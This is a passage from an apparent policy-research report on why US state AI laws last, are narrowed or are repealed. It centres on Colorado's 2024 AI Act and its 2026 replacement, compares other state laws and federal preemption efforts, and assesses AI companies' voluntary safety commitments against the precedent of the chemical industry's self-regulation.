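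Connecticut and Virginia considered similar bills, but neither state enacted them. Connecticut's Senate passed SB 2 in April 2024, but the House never voted on it after Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, threatened a veto. The Senate passed another version in 2025, but the House did not take that up either. Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094 in early 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it that March, arguing that it would discourage new jobs and investment. Connecticut has since enacted a different AI law, the CART Act. According to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), it began to impose duties on 1 October 2026, including a requirement that employers disclose in layoff notices whether AI was involved.

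The Connecticut and Virginia bills never became law, so they are not examples of withdrawn rules, but their failure left Colorado alone with a rule that its sponsor had expected other states to share. In the smoking study, cities were less likely to adopt a restriction when nearby cities lacked one. A lack of similar rules in other states may also push a state to give up a rule it has already adopted.

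### Adoption in 2024

Rodriguez introduced Colorado's AI bill on 10 April 2024. It cleared a Senate committee by one vote, and both chambers had passed it by 8 May, four weeks later, according to the legislative record in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

The Act's supporters stressed that it was new. *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law*, a press release on House sponsor Manny Rutinel's campaign site, Manny for Colorado, quoted Attorney General Phil Weiser calling the Act "a new standard for AI governance". Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill* welcomed the bill as a step in the right direction but warned that the state would have to enforce it aggressively.

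Some groups that represent workers opposed the Act, including the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's main labour federation, which testified against it at a House committee hearing (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). The Act therefore started without united support from the people it was meant to protect.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act on 17 May 2024. In a letter to the legislature, he wrote, partly out of concern, that the law made Colorado "among the first in the country" to try to regulate the AI industry on such a scale, as Health Law Advisor reported. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), he signed with reservations and asked lawmakers to revisit the Act in their 2025 session, before its requirements took effect.

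### Two years of trying to change it

Legislators could not agree on amendments in the 2025 regular session. Polis then called a special session for August, where they again failed to agree on amendments and only postponed the start date by five months, to 30 June 2026. Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that Polis was concerned about high costs for the state, local governments and businesses.

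That autumn the governor convened a work group to draft a new framework. The group included lawmakers and the attorney general's office and met for about six months.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the Act. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI mainly argued that the rules on discrimination would force developers to re-engineer their models to express views the state preferred, which would breach the First Amendment's protection of speech. xAI also invoked due process, equal protection and the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits how far a state can burden trade with other states.

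The federal government joined the suit on 24 April, its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under an executive order of December 2025. The Justice Department argued that the Act violated the Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in impact between groups, which in the department's view would make them discriminate by race and sex. It also objected on equal protection grounds to the Act's exemption for systems that a company used solely to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

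Three days later, magistrate judge Cyrus Chung suspended enforcement at the joint request of Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department, although McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026) describes the order as blocking the state. Under the terms reported in Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the state would not penalise or investigate any violation that occurred up to 14 days after the court ruled on a preliminary injunction. xAI had not yet filed its motion for that injunction. MLex's *Colorado AG's agreement to pause enforcement of state AI law* (2026) quotes Chung's reasoning that the pause would spare everyone the cost of litigating and harm nobody. No judge had decided whether the Act was constitutional.

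Weiser agreed because the legislature might soon replace the law, according to Law360's *X. AI LLC v. Weiser* (2026). Rodriguez and Senate president James Coleman introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. It passed by much larger majorities than the 2024 law, according to the Colorado General Assembly.

| Vote | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, first passage | 23–11 | 34–1 |
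| House | 41–22 | 57–6 |
| Senate, after House changes | 28–7 | 34–1 |

The lawmakers who wrote the first law also backed the second. Rodriguez was a lead sponsor of both, and Brianna Titone and Rutinel, who had carried the 2024 bill in the House, co-sponsored the 2026 bill. Nineteen senators, including Republicans such as Barbara Kirkmeyer and Cleave Simpson, sponsored the 2026 bill, up from six in 2024.

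Consumer and civil rights groups also supported the replacement. The state's ACLU, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition and the Community Economic Defense Project testified in favour of it at the Senate hearing on 5 May (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). Their support doesn't show that they preferred the new bill to the old Act, because with enforcement suspended and the Justice Department in court, the alternative may have been no law at all.

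The sponsors presented the change as balanced. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, Coleman said that the bill reflected "years of work" and that businesses could reasonably comply with it. Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* credits many of its provisions to the governor's task force.

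### What lawmakers dropped, kept and added

The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), replaces the term "high-risk AI system" with "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT). It covers ADMT when its output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

| Fate | Provision | Detail |
|---|---|---|
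| Dropped | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | The new text does not use the term |
| Dropped | Risk programmes, impact assessments and yearly reviews | Nothing replaces them |
| Dropped | Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Nothing replaces them |
| Dropped | Relief for small deployers | Size no longer matters |
| Dropped | Coverage of legal services | The other seven areas remain |
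| Kept | Notice before a decision | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Kept | Explanation after an unfavourable decision | Due within 30 days |
| Kept | Correction of wrong personal data | Excludes opinions, predictions and scores |
| Kept, with changes | Human review | Only where "commercially reasonable", but the reviewer must be able to overturn the decision |
| Kept, with changes | Documents from developers to deployers | No need to describe tests for discrimination |
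| Kept | Enforcement by the attorney general alone | Individuals still cannot sue under the law |
| Added | 60 days to fix a violation | Until 2030, and not guaranteed for knowing or repeated violations |
| Added | Division of fault in discrimination cases | Developers answer only for uses they intended or marketed |
| Added | Limits on contracts that shift this liability | Such clauses are generally void |
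| Added | Compulsory rule-making | The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 |

The legislature also moved the 2024 Act's disclosure duty to a chatbot safety law passed in the same session. The Act had required companies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, unless this was obvious. The chatbot law now requires a similar disclosure from chatbot operators.

The new vocabulary seems to come from California, whose privacy regulator had been writing rules on "ADMT" for years. California's definition, like Colorado's, concerns technology that processes personal information and uses computation. Colorado's lawmakers replaced the multistate group's terms with ones that companies would already have to know for California, but they did not copy California's rules. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's rules apply only when the technology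 substantially replaces human judgment and only to businesses above certain thresholds, while Colorado's also reach tools that merely guide a decision. California, however, lets people opt out of some automated decisions unless the business offers a human appeal.

### A repeal with a late start

Lawyers generally say that the 2024 Act never took effect. Morrison Foerster (2026) wrote that it "will not take effect", and Zweifel-Keegan calls it "never implemented". Both are right in practice, but the Act became law on the day Polis signed it, with duties due to start later. The final sections of the new law make the repeal effective on 1 January 2027, apart from a few provisions on rule-making and funding that applied at once.

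On a literal reading, the old duties therefore began on 30 June 2026 and last until the end of the year. The state treated part of the old text as in force in August 2026, when the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) cited a rule-making power from the 2024 Act. The court's order protects companies from penalties for this period, and Weiser had promised not to enforce the Act. A study of how long rules last would best date the Act's end to May 2026, when the legislature decided to end it, and note that it was never enforced.

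### Retreat or repair

Lawyers who compared the two laws disagree about how much of the old one survived. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) calls the new framework "decidedly narrower" and says it leaves out many of the old law's most controversial parts. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) calls it "far from a deregulatory measure" because it gives individuals rights and covers a wider range of companies and activities in the industries it targets. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) takes Goodwin's view in its title.

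The argument for calling the new law a repair is that people affected by automated decisions keep several rights. Applicants turned down by a landlord or lender can still learn that software played a part, correct the data and ask for a human to review the decision. Small employers, which the old law largely exempted, must now respect those rights too. Discrimination by software also remains illegal under Colorado's general anti-discrimination laws, and the new law confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable for it.

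Colorado's new law repaired the 2024 Act's system of notices and appeals but abandoned the Act's main purpose, which was to prevent discrimination in advance. The 2024 Act required companies to look for discriminatory patterns in their software's decisions. The new law leaves that to the people affected, who may never discover them. A rejected applicant can correct a wrong employment date but cannot see whether the software rejects women more often than men, because that pattern shows only across many applicants.

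### What lawmakers could have learned

Lawmakers had no results from the Act to learn from, so replacing it was not learning in the sense used here, although they did find out other things between 2024 and 2026.

Colorado lawmakers heard more about the AI Act's costs than its benefits. State agencies and local governments also make decisions about public benefits and jobs, so they too would have had to comply, and they could take their concerns directly to the governor. Employers also complained. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the required programmes, assessments and reviews as "onerous". These complaints were forecasts, mostly from people who would have had to pay, and they did not estimate the Act's benefits, such as how many people the assessments would have protected from discrimination.

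Legislators also learned that the law would be expensive to defend and that they could not agree on amendments without a deadline. The second vote was very different from the first, and by Fernandez and Rodrik's reasoning, this means that something had changed. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship throughout, so a change in the majority does not explain the result. The remaining candidates are the cost forecasts and outside pressure.

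### Competition, coercion and show

Considerable evidence supports competition for business as an explanation for the repeal. Technology firms warned that they would avoid the state, Polis spoke about costs to business, and the sponsors of the replacement promised a "vibrant business environment". The governors of Connecticut and Virginia had similar worries and stopped their states' bills earlier in the process. However, threats to leave are easy to make, and firms that oppose a law have a reason to exaggerate. If lawmakers had cared only about attracting business, they would probably not have extended the replacement to the smallest companies or kept a right to human review.

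The argument that federal coercion led to the repeal starts with the timing. The bill appeared one week after the Justice Department joined the suit, and it removed both features the department had attacked: the duty to prevent unintended differences in impact and the exemption for diversity efforts. This is what one would expect if legislators were acting under pressure.

Other dates count against coercion as the main cause. Polis asked for changes in May 2024, and the legislature tried twice to amend the Act in 2025, before the executive order and the lawsuit. The governor's work group had also been meeting since the autumn, and a 24-page bill that passed within two weeks was surely in preparation before xAI sued. Members of the group may still have had the executive order in mind as they wrote. The state would most likely have narrowed the Act anyway. The lawsuit probably made lawmakers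 settle on a text before 30 June and gave defenders of the old Act less reason to hold out.

Federal pressure continued after the repeal. In July 2026, a Trump administration proposal against state AI laws singled out Colorado's (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

Symbolic politics explains the Act's adoption better than its repeal. Supporters emphasized being first, and the 2024 Act included no money for enforcement. But a law written only for show does not usually contain detailed yearly duties, and companies would not have fought so hard against one that required nothing of them. The Act seems to have had real duties but weak support, since Polis signed its replacement 47 days before those duties were due to start.

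Colorado also fits the prediction that rules not yet in force end sooner, but this does not show that the delay caused the repeal. The governor doubted the Act from the day he signed it and treated the 20 months before it was due to take effect as time to change it, so weak support may explain both the delay and the repeal.

### The replacement approaches its own start date

The new law is now in the same situation in which the old one failed. On 11 August 2026 the attorney general's office published draft rules that would also place duties on companies between the original developer and the final user, according to Byte Back (2026). The draft rules would restore the 2024 Act's requirement that companies give the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, which the legislature had removed. The 2026 law requires only a description of the decision and of the software's role.

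Business groups objected that the rules went beyond the law. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the state to delay the duties until at least 12 months after the final rules, or at least to phase them in. Crenshaw also complained that the state had published no figures on compliance costs. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

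The attorney general's office kept the start date of 1 January 2027 in its October draft, and that date still stood on 20 November, when Zweifel-Keegan described the law as about to begin. The office offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The law sets the date unconditionally, although Davis Polk describes the start as depending on the attorney general finishing the rules in time. Enforcement could still start later, because xAI's suit remained open in October and LawFuel reported that the agreed pause also covers the new law.

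Colorado's next regular legislative session starts after 1 January, so lawmakers could postpone the law before then only in another special session. Polis and Weiser both reach their term limits that month. Crenshaw points out that a promise of lenient enforcement does not bind future decisions, and a new attorney general will soon make those decisions.

Some evidence of the law's effects may come from the attorney general, who must report each January from 2028 how many cases the office has brought and how many companies fixed violations or failed to do so. This requirement expires on 1 January 2030, along with the 60-day period for fixing violations, so lawmakers can count on only two reports. The law gives the attorney general's office $46,190 and less than half of one employee's time for the first budget year, so a low number of cases may reflect limited staffing more than compliance.

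## Other state AI laws that lasted, were narrowed or were struck down

American states have passed several hundred other AI laws since 2023. Lawyers and researchers have followed a few of these closely enough to compare them with Colorado's repealed law.

### Thousands of bills, hundreds of laws

No single source has counts of state AI bills for every year. Figures for the early years come from *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) and *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Figures for 2024 and 2025 come from MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Figures for 2026 come from Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) and Babwah Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

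| Year | Bills introduced | Bills enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | 181 | 27 | 15% |
| 2023 | 191 | 14 | 7% |
| 2024 | 634 | 99 | 16% |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| 2026 | More than 1,500 | 109 by 1 July | Not yet known |

The sources define an AI bill differently, so small changes between rows mean little. For 2024, the VCU Wilder School counted 470 bills, while MultiState counted 634. For 2025, Babwah Brennen counted 159 laws, while MultiState counted 144. Babwah Brennen counted 109 laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025.

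Most bills never become law, and many never leave the committee that first receives them. Most states have two-year sessions, so a bill that stalls in the first year can often come back in the second. If it is still stalled when the session ends, it dies without anyone having voted against it. A failed bill is not a withdrawn rule, because nobody ever had to obey it. States added 144 AI rules in 2025, while 1,064 bills failed to become law that year. Counting those bills as reversals would make it look as if states were abandoning AI rules.

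The number of laws also overstates how many rules bind companies. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, sorted 386 bills by theme as of October 2025. Bills on responsible governance, which mostly set up institutions, passed most often, at 38.6 percent (44 of 114). Only 15.5 percent of bills on transparency and trust had passed.

### What predicts adoption

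Parinandi and colleagues applied the event history method of the lottery study to AI. They followed each state from 2017 until it passed its first AI law, and tested whether 15 conditions affected the likelihood of adoption in a given year. States were less likely to adopt when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that lawmakers feared voters would think AI destroys jobs. States with larger economies and those where Democrats controlled the whole government were somewhat more likely to adopt, but the evidence for both was weaker. Adoption by a neighbouring state or by a state with similar politics made no significant difference.

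This is only weak evidence that states ignored one another. The model had 15 conditions and at most 27 laws, or fewer than two adoptions per condition, when a common rule of thumb is about ten. Inflation was a single national figure for each year, so its effect is hard to separate from anything else that happened in those years. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also cut many legislative sessions short. The data also combine very different laws, from Colorado's limits on insurers' algorithms to a Utah partnership between universities and companies.

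In more than 1,700 votes by individual legislators across 32 roll calls, liberals and Democrats were more likely to support AI bills that protected consumers, while bills on economic development divided the parties less clearly. Party-line voting also grew faster on AI than on other subjects between 2019 and 2022. If that trend continued, a change in party control should threaten consumer protection laws more than it threatens task forces.

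Comparing the text of bills can reveal copying that a map of neighbouring states misses. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to April 2025 with three model bills. One reportedly came from Workday, a company that sells human resources software, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators. A bill counted as highly similar if at least ten sentences in a model bill closely matched sentences in it.

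Twelve bills matched the Lawyers' Committee text, nine matched Workday's and four matched the Council's, so at most 25 bills, or 1.4 percent, were close copies. Matches with Workday's text fell from five in 2024 to one in the first months of 2025. Pham and colleagues think news coverage of the company's role may be part of the reason.

The test misses looser borrowing. Connecticut's SB 2, which journalists had linked to the Workday text, fell below the threshold. The test also could not detect the wording that Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia legislators shared through their working group, because it compared bills only with three model texts.

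States copied more openly when they wrote nonbinding guidance on AI in schools. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined documents from 35 states and Puerto Rico. It found that 78 percent cited TeachAI, a nonprofit, and that some reproduced its model guidance almost word for word. When states cited one another, they mostly cited a few early adopters such as Oregon and Washington. The topics a state covered were unrelated to its politics, population or resources.

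This is good evidence of emulation, since the first guidance appeared only in August 2023 and states could have known little about its results. Fewer than half of the states committed to reviewing their guidance on a schedule. By Meyer and Rowan's reasoning, guidance without a scheduled review could last a long time, because nobody is due to check whether it works.

### Utah narrows its disclosure law

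In March 2024 Utah became the first state to pass a law aimed specifically at generative AI. It required people in licensed occupations, such as accountants, psychologists and nurses, to tell customers at the start of any interaction that they were dealing with generative AI. Other businesses had to disclose this only if a customer asked. The law took effect on 1 May 2024 and was due to expire a year later.

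Utah legislators amended the state's generative AI consumer protection law in March 2025. According to Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025), people in licensed occupations now have to disclose their use of AI without being asked only in "high-risk" interactions. These involve both sensitive data, such as health or financial records, and personal advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant decision. An accountant's automated appointment reminder no longer requires disclosure. Businesses that disclose their use of AI throughout every interaction also gain protection from enforcement. The state can still impose fines of $2,500 per violation.

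The same legislators extended the law to July 2027. The expiry date had forced them to look at it again, which gave them a chance to repair it. They could also have ended it by doing nothing, which is how California's ban on facial recognition in body cameras lapsed.

Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored both the law and the amendments, said the original wording covered many businesses whose use of AI probably posed little risk to consumers. Amending the law was closer to learning from experience than Colorado's repeal was, because the amended law had already been in force for almost a year. But his reason was the law's breadth, and he did not cite evidence on whether the disclosures had helped anyone.

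### Frontier model laws in California and New York

California's SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have let the state attorney general sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress* notes that Newsom signed 18 narrower AI laws the same year.

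Newsom then asked a group of researchers for advice, and in their report they favoured disclosure and incident reporting. The vetoed bill's successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, follows that approach. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require a shutdown switch or outside audits. Many of the companies it covers had already published similar frameworks voluntarily, so the added cost was small.

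In California, bargaining over AI rules happened before the state adopted a law. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broad bill, and legislators returned with a narrower one. Colorado's governor signed a bill despite similar doubts, so the same argument took place after adoption and led to a repeal.

New York kept the RAISE Act but narrowed it. Legislators passed the act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that they would amend it to resemble California's law. The amended act drops a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also cuts the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Its requirements are due to start on 1 January 2027.

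The governor made these amendments a condition of signing, as New York governors often do, so counting them as a softening would be misleading. Someone who compared only the text signed in December with the text later in force would mistake a single negotiation for a reversal.

Similar laws have spread slowly. Babwah Brennen reports that by July 2026 Illinois legislators had passed a frontier AI bill that added yearly outside audits, one of the requirements in the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. Connecticut had adopted only the whistleblower protections.

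### Texas bans harmful intent

Texas legislators first considered a broad bill that, much like Colorado's, put duties on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. In early 2025 they dropped it for a narrower one, HB 149, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids people to develop or deploy AI with intent to cause certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. A difference in outcomes between groups is not enough to prove intent to discriminate. The law also requires state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

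A lender whose software rejects more women than men therefore breaks the Texas law only if the lender intended that result. Under Colorado's 2024 act, the lender could have been liable for failing to take reasonable care to prevent it. The Texas law requires almost nothing of companies that mean no harm, so few of them have a reason to seek its repeal.

### Laws on deepfakes

Deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) attract more legislation than almost any other AI topic. Pham and colleagues put 542 of their bills in a category for synthetic content and generative AI, the largest of seven. In 2023, three states passed laws on AI or deepfakes in political advertising. By 2025, more than half of the states had laws on digital replicas or other deepfakes, many aimed at sexual images, according to Brookings.

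The two California laws that Judge Mendez struck down in August 2025 both concerned elections. The first conflicted with a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what other people post. The second restricted political speech, which courts protect more strongly than almost any other kind.

Laws against sexual deepfakes have fared differently. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim's request. The act added to state laws instead of displacing them. Both kinds of law restrict speech and put duties on platforms, so a law's survival seems to depend more on its subject than on its form.

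Mendez's rulings do not bind courts in other states, so similar election laws elsewhere stay in force until someone challenges them successfully. Their survival is weak evidence that they are constitutional and no evidence that they reduce deception.

### Six laws compared

| Law | Main duty | Who bears the cost | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, 2024 | Disclose generative AI when asked or in high-risk interactions | Licensed occupations and other businesses that use chatbots | Narrowed in 2025, expires in July 2027 |
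| California, SB 53, 2025 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | A few very large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act, 2025 | Similar to SB 53 | A few very large developers | Amended as agreed, starts in January 2027 |
| Texas, HB 149, 2025 | Avoid AI meant to cause listed harms | Mainly state agencies and people who intend harm | In force since January 2026 |
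| California, two election deepfake laws, 2024 | Block or refrain from publishing deceptive content | Large platforms and people who post | Struck down in August 2025 |

### Federal pressure on state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill, but House majority leader Steve Scalise conceded that this "wasn't the best place" for it, Bloomberg Government reported in *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

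President Trump signed an executive order the same month. It set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome" and directed the Commerce Department to consider withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so its effect depended on lawsuits and funding. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

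Direct pressure on Republican legislators worked better. In February 2026 the White House sent Cullimore, by then majority leader of the Utah Senate, a one-sentence memo calling HB 286 "unfixable". The bill would have made frontier developers publish safety and child protection plans. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was pressing the bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, to drop it. A committee had backed the bill unanimously, but the House set it aside and never held a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026). Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure* describes similar pressure in Florida. This coercion had no legal force. It stopped new rules but did not end existing ones.

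Across all states, the effect of the pressure is hard to see. By July 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws that year, down from 39 at the same point in 2025, although ten of the other 21 legislatures were still in session. If the threat to broadband money had deterred states, those with the most to lose should have been less likely to pass AI laws. States without new AI laws had been allotted an average of $921 million, compared with $742 million for states with them, but Babwah Brennen points out that counting California, which was expected to act later in the year, among the states with new laws would reverse the gap.

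The content of the laws changed more clearly. The executive order exempted child safety and data centres from its proposals for preemption, and states legislated heavily on both. They passed 14 laws on companion chatbots, eight in Republican-controlled states and six in Democratic-controlled ones. Babwah Brennen thinks both subjects would have drawn attention anyway, so the order may have influenced legislators only slightly. Over the same months, broad laws against algorithmic discrimination almost disappeared.

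Congress is still considering preempting state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that would override state laws on developers' liability and asked Congress to enact it by the end of the year, a deadline Proskauer (2026) called ambitious. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban would probably suspend the California and New York frontier laws but not Utah's disclosure duty, because that duty concerns how businesses use AI.

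CBS News reported that Congress had stalled on AI by September (*As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026), and no preemption law had passed by early December. Londono (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026) expects the Congress elected in November to want stricter AI rules, which would have to survive a presidential veto. Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026) expects state laws to keep varying but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

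Earlier state policies are little help in predicting whether that will happen. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (Connor and Clauset, 2018) covers 170 policies that began in the states, 81 of which became national. Its best model used 40 characteristics of the policies and their early adopters and was right 57 percent of the time, while always guessing that a policy would not become national would have been right 52 percent of the time. The study excluded alcohol prohibition because states had reversed it.

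### What separates the laws that lasted

The surviving laws require little of most companies. Utah's law lasted after legislators narrowed its scope, Texas's forbids only intentional harm, and SB 53 applies to a few developers that were already doing much of what it requires. Colorado's 2024 act, by contrast, imposed yearly work on thousands of employers, lenders and landlords. The prediction that organised opposition shortens a rule's life needs adjusting, because SB 53 has lasted even though the largest AI developers are as well organised as any lobby. How much a rule adds to their costs probably matters more than how well they are organised.

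Surviving laws also took effect sooner. Utah's took effect within two months of passage, SB 53 about three months after signing and Texas's about six, compared with more than 20 months for Colorado's act. This fits the prediction that rules are most at risk before they take effect. But a law with light requirements needs less preparation, so a short delay may be another sign of light requirements.

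These comparisons involve very few laws, all included because someone had already written about what happened to them. SB 53 and the Texas law have been in force for only 11 months. Even if each had a 30 percent chance of ending in any year, both would survive their first year about half the time.

State AI laws as a whole look stable. The yearly figures add up to about 366 laws from 2023 to mid-2026, with a combined age of roughly 570 years by December 2026. The four known endings or narrowings are Colorado's repeal, Utah's amendments and the two California rulings. Together they work out to a rate of about 0.7 percent a year. Matching the yearly rate of 3.8 percent for Lewis's federal agencies would take about 22 endings. Nobody has checked what happened to all 366 laws, many of which only set up task forces, so there could be more endings than have been reported.

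All four laws that ended or were narrowed dated from 2024, when legislators had few earlier AI laws to learn from. A fairer test would start with the 99 laws that MultiState counted for that year. Researchers would rate each law's breadth and cost without knowing its fate, then check which were still in force.

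## Company safety commitments

California's SB 53 added little to the costs of the largest AI developers because many of them had already promised to publish safety frameworks. If rules end sooner when a single actor can undo them, these voluntary promises should be among the least durable AI rules. The best known, Anthropic's promise to pause when its safety measures fell behind, lasted 29 months.

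### How the promises spread

In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to have outsiders test their models before release, to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and to protect their models' weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered much the same issues.

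Sixteen companies made the same promises within about a year because one government had asked them all, so they had no need to copy one another. None faced a penalty for refusing, though each knew that the government could regulate it.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy a week after the second group signed. Anthropic (2023) credited much of the design to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, a testing organisation now called METR. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. All three call for stricter safeguards as models gain more dangerous abilities. In its review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) claims credit for encouraging the other two. That is plausible, although the British government was also urging developers to adopt such policies in late 2023.

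At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in the days before the Paris summit, as would be expected if they were responding to the deadline. The content of the frameworks shows more emulation, since Williams and Freund note that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

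Two more sets of promises followed in the autumn of 2026. In one, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

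In November ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Google and Meta did not sign. The signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The companies in Seoul had agreed that some risks should stop them from developing or deploying a model.

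### What the scores measure

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score all 16 signers on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

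A zero for security may mean that a company has weak security or that it doesn't describe its security publicly, and the rubric doesn't distinguish between the two. A company that kept every promise but published nothing about it would fail. The scores also don't show what the commitments changed, because they include no earlier measurement and no comparison with companies that did not sign.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice from the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 52 percent.

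When safety commitments are graded on their text, a company that promises to pause but never would can outscore one that admits it would carry on. If investors and lawmakers relied on such grades, companies would have a reason to write stronger promises than they intended to keep.

### The chemical industry's precedent

Older industries offer better evidence on whether voluntary promises change what companies do. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded by launching a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s. The association required its members to adopt the programme's safety and environmental codes but did not expel those that fell short.

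*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions reports that federal law requires from factories whether or not they belong to a programme. It estimated how much each factory polluted for its size and type of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, so joining had required little of them and may have protected them from some criticism.

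In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) re-examined the question using a method meant to account for dirtier companies' tendency to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent.

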